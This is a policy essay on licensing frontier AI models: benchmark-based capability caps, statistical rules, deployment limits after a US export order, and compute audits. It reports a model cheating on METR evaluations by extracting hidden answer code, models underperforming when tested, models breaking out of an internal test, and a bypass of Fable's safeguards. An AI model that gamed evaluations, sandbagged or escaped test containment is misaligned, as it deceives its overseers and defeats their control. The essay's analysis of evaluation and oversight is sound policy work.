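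Even careful readers can miss the difference. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness.

The regulator can't correct for the harness with a fixed percentage, because the choice of harness sometimes makes no difference. METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models. Neither product significantly changed the time horizon of the model tested in it, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

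ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which makes sense because one compares models on equal terms and the other estimates a model's best performance. A cap should be based on best performance, since a customer or a thief will use whatever harness works. The licence should require tests in both a neutral harness and the developer's own, and count the higher score. Testers should also give the model the tools a real user would have. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote search programs and planners for each game.

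### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

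| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Under a cap, its normal rule would give the developer a reason not to correct cheating, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although extracting hidden code is a hacking skill and ought to count in a cybersecurity test.

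The licence could require the tester to repair the faulty tasks and run them again, which would avoid the choice between these rules. If cheating still affected more than, say, 5% of runs, the result would be inconclusive and the developer could not use the model. The licence should also specify the wording of the instructions, because METR believes the wording can affect how often models cheat.

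### Running out of hard tasks

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 test tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A regulator enforcing a 24-hour limit could not have told from this estimate whether the model exceeded it.

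More tasks help, but they are slow and expensive to make. In January, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, doubling the number that take at least eight hours. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate how long the others take. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and warns in the rest of its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

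A licence that named only "METR's time horizon" would also leave open which tasks and which statistical method to use. METR's March analysis gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. Correcting a statistical mistake had just lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The Mythos result also applied to a version that Anthropic never launched. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on a statistics blog, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. The post's author had used other benchmark results to predict a 40.3-hour horizon for the launch version. If that was roughly right, a regulator with a 24-hour limit could have cleared the early version and let Anthropic release a model well above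 the limit.

### Tests that change after adoption

Benchmarks can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Rejecting correct solutions understates a model's capability and could hide a breach of the cap. Training on test problems inflates the model's score, so a cap would give developers a good reason to keep those problems out of their training data.

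Epoch AI has had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and models have almost exhausted the hardest tier. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98% for Astra on the corrected set. A cap of 50% would have looked very generous when the tier was new, but the test can now hardly distinguish a model as good as Astra from a much better one.

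If the licence names a test version, the developer knows the rule, but the regulator must keep using that test even if it stops working. Letting the regulator switch versions freely avoids this problem, but a model that complied under the old version may then exceed the limit under the new one.

A reference model largely solves the problem of keeping a capability limit constant when tests are replaced. The licence could set the limit at the performance of the developer's best released model on the day the cap took effect, and require the developer to keep an unchanged copy. When a test needs replacing, the tester runs the reference model on the new version, and its score becomes the new limit. Every later model must be compared with the same reference, because small permitted gains would accumulate if each model were compared with the one before it.

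### Who bears the error

Any test samples a model's abilities, so its score comes with a margin of error, and the licence has to say who bears it. Suppose the limit is 50% on a test of 200 independent tasks, and a new model solves 92 of them, or 46%. The margin of error is:

*1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.069*

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 39% to 53%, which includes the limit. The table compares how three rules treat a model with a true success rate of 55%, which should fail, and one with a true rate of 45%, which should pass.

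| Rule | Most tasks a model can solve and still pass | Chance that the 55% model passes | Chance that the 45% model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show a breach: fail only if the whole interval is above 50% | 113 | 69% | Under 0.1% |
| Score alone decides | 100 | 9% | 7% |
| Developer must show compliance: pass only if the whole interval is below 50% | 86 | Under 0.1% | 69% |

The model that solved 92 tasks passes unless the developer has to show compliance. Using the score alone is a possible compromise, but it treats a test of 20 tasks as if it were as reliable as a test of 2,000.

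The choice also affects whether the developer wants a better test. The developer benefits from a small, noisy test if the regulator must show a breach, but has a reason to pay for more tasks if it must show compliance itself. Increasing the test from 200 tasks to 800 would cut the chance of wrongly failing the 45% model from 69% to 19%. Running the same 200 tasks four times would help much less, because the model tends to succeed or fail on the same ones. When METR calculates its confidence intervals, it allows for this by resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

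Real results show how much depends on the rule. The next table applies a 24-hour limit to METR's published horizons.

| Model | Horizon (95% interval), in hours | Regulator must show a breach | Estimate alone decides | Developer must show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8–20.4) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 (5–40) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
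| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 (8.5–55) | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 (13–11,400) | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The regulator could not stop any of these models if it had to show a breach. The burden of proof should fall on the developer, which has already broken its licence and can pay for a more precise test. But with a test this noisy, placing the burden on the developer would come close to banning all new models.

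Comparing a new model with a reference model on the same tasks reduces the noise, because a task that is unusually hard for one is often hard for the other. METR's January post says that errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller for this reason. Suppose the reference model solves 90 of the 200 tasks and the new model solves 92. If 16 tasks are solved only by the new model and 14 only by the reference model, the difference is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 200 tasks would give a margin of 9.8 points.

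The new model could therefore be up to 6.4 points better than the reference model. The licence needs to allow some difference, since testing could not rule out some improvement even if the two models were identical. An allowance of 10 points would let this model pass.

When retesting a model, the tester should also combine the results of every test instead of accepting the latest. If passing depends only on the score, the 55% model has a 9% chance of passing a single test but a 37% chance of passing at least one of five separate tests.

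### Who runs the test, and when

For METR's recent evaluation of Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but cautions the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

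METR had deeper access at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report. A licence should let the regulator choose the tester and receive its full findings, even if the public sees a redacted version.

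Time is the main constraint on testing during training. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, although running the tests could in theory take only about a day. In the earlier example of a 42-day training run, a third of the run would pass during a two-week test. The tester could instead run a short automated test after each tenth of the planned compute, with an alarm level somewhat below the limit. If a checkpoint reached that level, the developer would have to pause training for a full test.

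A checkpoint from the middle of training can look much weaker than the finished model will be, because post-training has not yet drawn out its abilities. The tester should be able to fine-tune a copy on tasks similar to those in the test before scoring it. Models may also underperform when tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one.

The licence would have to settle the following terms before the first test.

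| Term | What the licence should specify |
|---|---|
| Test version | The tasks, scoring code and formula, with a private reserve set |
| Harness | A neutral one and the developer's own, with the higher score counting |
| Tools | Everything that customers or staff can give the model |
| Test-time budget | Tokens and time per task, increased until more makes little difference |
| Elicitation | Minimum staff time, separate practice tasks, fine-tuning and a version without guardrails |
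| Attempts | Runs per task, and whether one success is enough |
| Statistical rule | The interval, the allowance and who bears the error |
| Tester | Chosen by the regulator, paid for by the developer |
| Checkpoints | During training, before any internal use, before release and after any later training |

The number of attempts matters most for dangerous abilities. A model that succeeds at an attack 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If a real attacker could keep trying, the tester should count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. If a single failure would expose the attacker, the average success rate is more appropriate.

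A clause might read:

> (1) The licensee must not use or release a model until the regulator's tester has certified it. (2) The tester must certify a model if, on every test in the schedule, the upper end of the 95% interval for its lead over the reference model is below 10 percentage points. (3) An inconclusive test does not count as a pass. (4) A certificate covers one saved version of the model and lapses if the licensee trains that version further. (5) In paragraph (1), "use" includes research and generating data but excludes testing that the regulator has approved.

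Minor updates would need a quicker procedure, or the developer might delay a security fix while waiting for a new certificate. The regulator could let the developer make urgent fixes immediately and have the tester check them afterwards.

### When a model exceeds the limit

If a checkpoint scores above the limit before training ends, the developer should stop the run at once and keep the checkpoint, because the tester will need it. The developer should also move the model's parameters to storage with no internet connection and restrict access to a few named people. No one should use the model to write code or generate training data in the meantime.

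The developer should report to the regulator within a day, giving the score, the test settings, the compute used and a list of everyone who has had access. The regulator's tester would then repeat the test, which might take two or three weeks. The tester should use an isolated facility, because OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026.

If the combined results show that the model complies, training can resume with more frequent checks. If they don't, the developer could go back to the last compliant checkpoint and train it differently, or keep the stronger model in storage until the regulator lifts the cap. Storing it makes sense only if the storage is secure, so a developer the regulator capped for poor security might have to delete the model.

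The AI Futures Project says companies may need explicit plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected", and internal rules to make sure staff follow them. A regulator could require such a plan before each large run, including the name of the person with authority to stop the run. It should penalise developers that continue the run, use the model or hide the result after a high score, but not those that stop and report promptly. If it punished them too, developers would avoid looking for high scores.

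A model can also exceed the limit after release, without further training, if someone finds a better harness. The two settings that nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games did not change its parameters. If a released model exceeded the limit this way, the regulator would have to decide whether to withdraw a product that customers rely on or restrict the features that raised its score.

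## Limiting who may use a model and how

Instead of withdrawing a dangerous model, a regulator can limit its deployment scope (who may use it, how much, for which tasks and with which tools). In June 2026 the US government imposed such a limit on two of Anthropic's models, intending to exclude only foreigners. However, every customer lost access within hours, and most waited almost three weeks to get it back.

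### Six things to limit

| Dimension | What to count | Where to find it | What the records miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Verified organisations with access | Account, identity and payment records | People using shared or resold accounts |
| Volume | Tokens per customer per month | Billing records | One customer with many accounts |
| Tasks | Prohibited requests that the model completed | Request logs and test attacks | Prohibited tasks split into harmless-looking parts |
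| Tools and internet | Actions taken and outside connections made | Permission settings and network logs | Tools that customers run on their own machines |
| Release of weights (the model's parameters) | Copies outside approved sites | Storage and transfer logs | Copies made after one has left |
| Internal use | Staff and automated jobs using the model | Staff accounts and job logs | Work on unrecorded copies |

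Volume is the easiest of these to measure, because developers already charge business customers by the token. But the limit has to apply to each verified customer, not each account. If every account could use 100 million tokens a month, a competitor that wanted ten billion tokens for distillation would need only 100 accounts. With 20,000 accounts, it would need 500,000 tokens from each, which would look like ordinary use.

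Limits on permitted tasks are much harder to check. Developers use classifiers, small AI models that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. Suppose customers send ten million requests a day, including 1,000 for prohibited tasks, and the classifier blocks 99% of the prohibited requests and 1% of the others. It would block 990 prohibited requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, and would miss ten. An auditor who read 10,000 of the requests that got through would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of those ten.

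Auditors would learn more by attacking the classifier themselves. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the auditors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. They would learn little from this about methods they had not tried.

The developer also has to keep the logs until an auditor inspects them. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and says that even this has "real costs" with customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Under that policy, an auditor who came once a quarter could find two-thirds of the requests deleted. A licence could require the developer to keep account and volume records for a year and to let the auditor sample the requests every month.

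### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable went on general sale with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards.

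On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

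Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

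The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

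A licence could avoid this result by limiting access to groups that the developer can already identify, such as verified organisations. A regulator that wanted to limit access by nationality would have to give the developer time to build the checks.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Fable's customers receive answers to their questions, but not the model's parameters or code. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

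No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. A licensing statute could regulate access directly without calling it an export.

### How serious was the bypass?

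David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Those tests support Anthropic's account, but Anthropic ran them itself.

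The two sides had no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

A licence needs a scale like this, because almost any task limit will fail occasionally. If every bypass counted as a breach, the developer could not comply. The licence could instead penalise a developer for failing to report a bypass within a day or to repair it by a set deadline, which would be shorter for bypasses with higher scores. The regulator should set the scores, since a capped developer would benefit from low ones.

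### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on June 26, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions. For a few days, approved users had access to the version with fewer safeguards while the public version remained unavailable.

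The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases.

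The public learned the contents of these letters from journalists who had obtained copies. The government did not publish its evidence against Fable or a test for restoring access, and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for the criteria on June 18. They also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), who would decide and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

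Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### A restricted launch for GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on about July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

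OpenAI was formally free to refuse. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later said that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process.

Restricting a launch does much less damage than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on the model yet. A regulator that wants to limit deployment should therefore test a model before release whenever it can. Testing before release doesn't help when someone discovers a bypass later, as happened with Fable.

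Developers also limit deployment voluntarily. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected users and Fable to safer tasks before the government intervened. A licence could make such limits binding, so that the developer could not relax them when a competitor launched a stronger product.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a procedure for restricting a model. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined.

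Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before any request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

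Developers could agree to deployment caps through binding commitments. A developer might offer to sell a model only to verified companies until it had repaired a safeguard, and the Commission could hold it to that offer. Anthropic's promises to the US government are much harder to enforce, because no published decision gives them legal force.

A further regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how the Commission runs evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. Providers can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft regulation also provided for urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

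These powers are a weak substitute for a licence cap. Restricting a model's availability in the EU would not stop the developer from selling it elsewhere, and it might not cover a model the developer used only for its own research.

### What the developer can still do

The main advantage of a deployment cap is that it can take effect quickly. Anthropic disabled both models on the evening it received the order, whereas a cap on training compute might not affect the public until the next model was due. Compliance is also easy to check, since a regulator can open an ordinary account and try to use the model.

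But the developer can keep training unless the licence forbids it. The June order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos or building its successor.

A deployment cap could speed up research by freeing chips. Suppose a developer uses 250,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers, and the cap reduces that need by 40%. The developer could move 100,000 of them to research, where they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The licence should therefore freeze research computing at its level when the deployment cap takes effect. It should also limit internal use of the restricted model, while allowing testing and repairs.

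A cap on use burdens customers more than a training cap would. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, reports that the June order made businesses wary of relying on American frontier models and more interested in open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese. A cap that pushed customers towards models with weaker safeguards could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The regulator can limit this effect by letting existing customers continue low-risk uses and restricting only new customers or dangerous functions.

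### Resellers, affiliates and foreign users

Many people use a model through another company's product without knowing which model it is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model through an alias or a managed service. A licence should define the restricted model by its parameters, so that the restriction still applies if the product is renamed. It should also require resellers to identify their customers and cut off any that do not qualify.

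An approved customer could pass its access to an affiliate or contractor. Semafor reported US concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company. The developer should therefore check a customer's identity, who owns the company, and which affiliates will use the model.

Foreign access is difficult to control one person at a time. An internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, and does not show nationality. An employer knows its staff far better than the developer does, so the licence could make approved organisations responsible for their users and let an auditor check their records. The audit is essential because, as Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, rules of this kind turn companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests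 may conflict with the public's.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

Regulators cannot take back a model's weights once a developer has published them. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model privately, remove its classifiers and, as Kahn notes, get around any safeguards trained into it. A recall might remove the official download and stop companies from selling access, but private copies would remain.

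A ban on releasing weights has to take effect before publication. It should also cover any model the developer distils from the restricted one, since publishing a close copy could do almost as much harm. Cloud companies that host the model might also hold copies, so the licence should name every site where the weights may be stored.

These terms could be combined as follows:

> (1) The licensee must not let anyone outside the company use a restricted model, directly or through another business, except verified organisations in a class that the regulator has approved. (2) Each organisation and its affiliates share one monthly limit on tokens and must not resell access without the regulator's approval. (3) The licensee must block the tasks and tools listed in the schedule. (4) The licensee must keep the model's parameters at approved sites. (5) Inside the company, staff and automated systems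 may use the model only for testing, repairs and other approved work. (6) "Restricted model" includes any model trained from a restricted model's parameters or on its output.

### The risk of favouritism

A government that chooses who may use the best models can reward its friends and punish its opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Such an administration could also block one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

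The think tank's examples are hypothetical, but there were reasons to suspect the motives behind the June order. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The later request to OpenAI weakens the claim that the government singled Anthropic out, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because the government hasn't published its reasons.

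The think tank wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It also criticises the administration for declining to publish its framework for future releases, which the administration reportedly completed in August.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal court in Washington suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring a judge's approval is a strong protection against favouritism. But the threshold is far too high for a licence sanction, and the bill comes from a company it would bind. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model,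 which might prevent a licensing regulator from imposing a deployment cap.

A licence cap leaves less room for favouritism than the June order did, because the regulator must first establish a breach. The choice of users could still be abused, so the regulator should use published criteria to approve classes of customer, such as power companies that meet a stated security standard, and never pick individual companies. The developer would have to accept every qualifying applicant on equal terms, and an auditor could review its refusals.

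In an emergency, the regulator may need to restrict a model before writing criteria for doing so. It could act at once and publish its reasons within a week, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The restriction could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator had tested comparable models from other developers and shown why this one needed different treatment.

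## Checking what the developer's chips are doing

Once the regulator knows how many chips the developer has, it must still find out how they are used. It has to confirm the work the developer declares and find any work the developer leaves out. A capped developer could, for example, log a training run as serving customers, or record only half the chips a run used. Limits on training compute and research share both depend on catching such misreporting.

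### An easier problem than a treaty

Most technical research on these checks is about how the United States and China could monitor each other under a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a cheat would have a government's resources and might tamper with the chips themselves. Neither country would show the other its code, so researchers are looking for ways to prove a claim without revealing the evidence, or for a data centre that both governments trust to repeat part of the computation.

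A regulator dealing with a licensed company needs very little of this. It can read the code under a legal duty of confidentiality, question staff, demand accounts and prosecute anyone who lies. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because the threat of legal action can make companies comply. The AI Futures Project likewise expects embedded auditors with government backing to be enough within one country. Both views are informed judgements rather than test results, and the problem of hidden hardware remains.

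| Method | What the regulator collects | What it can show | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and declarations | Job logs, saved models, signatures | What the developer claimed at the time | Few, until someone opens the records |
| Embedded auditors | Whatever the staff can see | Whether the records match the work | Potentially everything |
| Reconciliation | Chip-hours, power readings, cloud bills | How much computing is unexplained | Fleet size and sales volumes |
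| Workload classification | Power, network and memory readings | The probable type of work | Very few |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and saved models | Whether the recorded work gives the recorded result | Methods and data in the sample |
| Hardware attestation | Signed reports from chips | Which program ran, or how many operations | Very few |
| Whistleblower channels | Reports from staff and suppliers | Work that nobody recorded | Whatever the person knows |

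### Records and signed declarations

The basic record is a log of every job, as Dean and Larsen propose, including the job's code. For training, the developer should also keep regular checkpoints. A full checkpoint of a 300-billion-parameter model takes up about 5 terabytes, so daily checkpoints from a 42-day run would take up about 200 terabytes. Storing them would cost a few thousand dollars a month, compared with about $100 million to rent 50,000 chips for the run.

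A developer could rewrite its logs before an inspection. The regulator could detect this if the developer had sent it a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents. A match proves that the log hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made, but not that it was true when the developer wrote it.

Signed declarations make falsifying a log riskier for the people responsible. Scher points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes the heads of American public companies certify their financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. He also suggests collecting declarations from at least five employees in different divisions. This is cheap, and although he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary, it would at least make it hard for a company's executives to claim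 they didn't know a log was false.

### Embedded auditors

Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and Scher proposes the same for AI developers. An embedded auditor can ask why a job ran, compare the answer with the code, and notice projects that never appear in reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, describes the first team, from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks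 a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These terms are good by industry standards, but they would not support a compute audit because customer data and model architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, an auditor probably couldn't learn how many active parameters a model has, which the usual formula for training compute requires. The auditor would also struggle to confirm that chips reported as serving customers were really doing so without seeing any customer data.

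OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
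- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring, while Goodfire analyses models during training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

None of these is a compute audit, although METR's records of that one run would be useful for one.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also withhold information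 from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but finds it falls short of Altman's pledge. He accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord, a September agreement in which AI companies promised to use independent assessors. Both companies run their programmes voluntarily and chose their own evaluators. A regulator would have to make those choices itself.

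Outside reviewers can be useful even with less access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind that conclusion provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Under a cap, an auditor could check such a claim against job logs instead of asking employees for their impressions.

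The larger problem is how much material there is to review. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. IFP hopes that AI inspectors could eventually read a company's secrets, report only whether it had broken a rule, and then forget the rest. For now, auditors should use AI to choose which records to read, not to decide whether the developer complied.

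A permanent team of auditors is cheap compared with the chips it would supervise. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, while renting 500,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost almost $9 billion.

### Reconciling the chip-hours

An auditor can check the logs as a whole with a fuller version of felipecalerof's subtraction test. The auditor takes the chip-hours available and subtracts every use the developer can document, and the developer has to explain the rest.

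The table does this for an invented developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents over a 90-day quarter.

| Item | Evidence | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Chip register | 1,080 |
| Customer service | Job logs and token bills | −756 |
| Declared research, including training | Job logs and advance notices | −150 |
| Repairs, faults and idle time | Maintenance logs and power readings | −120 |
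| **Unexplained** | | **54** |

The unexplained hours are only 5% of the total, but at 40% utilisation they are enough for 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about three-quarters of a 10^26 FLOP cap.

A developer could avoid leaving such a gap by logging the training run as serving customers, but the log can be checked against customers' bills. At 10% utilisation, which is plausible for serving customers, an H100 running a model with 300 billion active parameters processes about 590,000 tokens an hour, so the 756 million hours should yield about 450 trillion tokens. If the bills cover a tenth fewer tokens than that, about 76 million hours are in doubt, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

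The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation of 10%. At 9%, the missing tokens would have an innocent explanation. Auditors should therefore measure how many tokens each type of server processes under real traffic, and repeat the measurement when the developer changes its software. They also need to check that the customers are genuine.

For rented chips, cloud companies' billing records provide an independent measure of how much compute a developer has used. Ansari describes a proposal in which these companies would also set warnings that trigger when a customer reaches a given fraction of a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's code or data.

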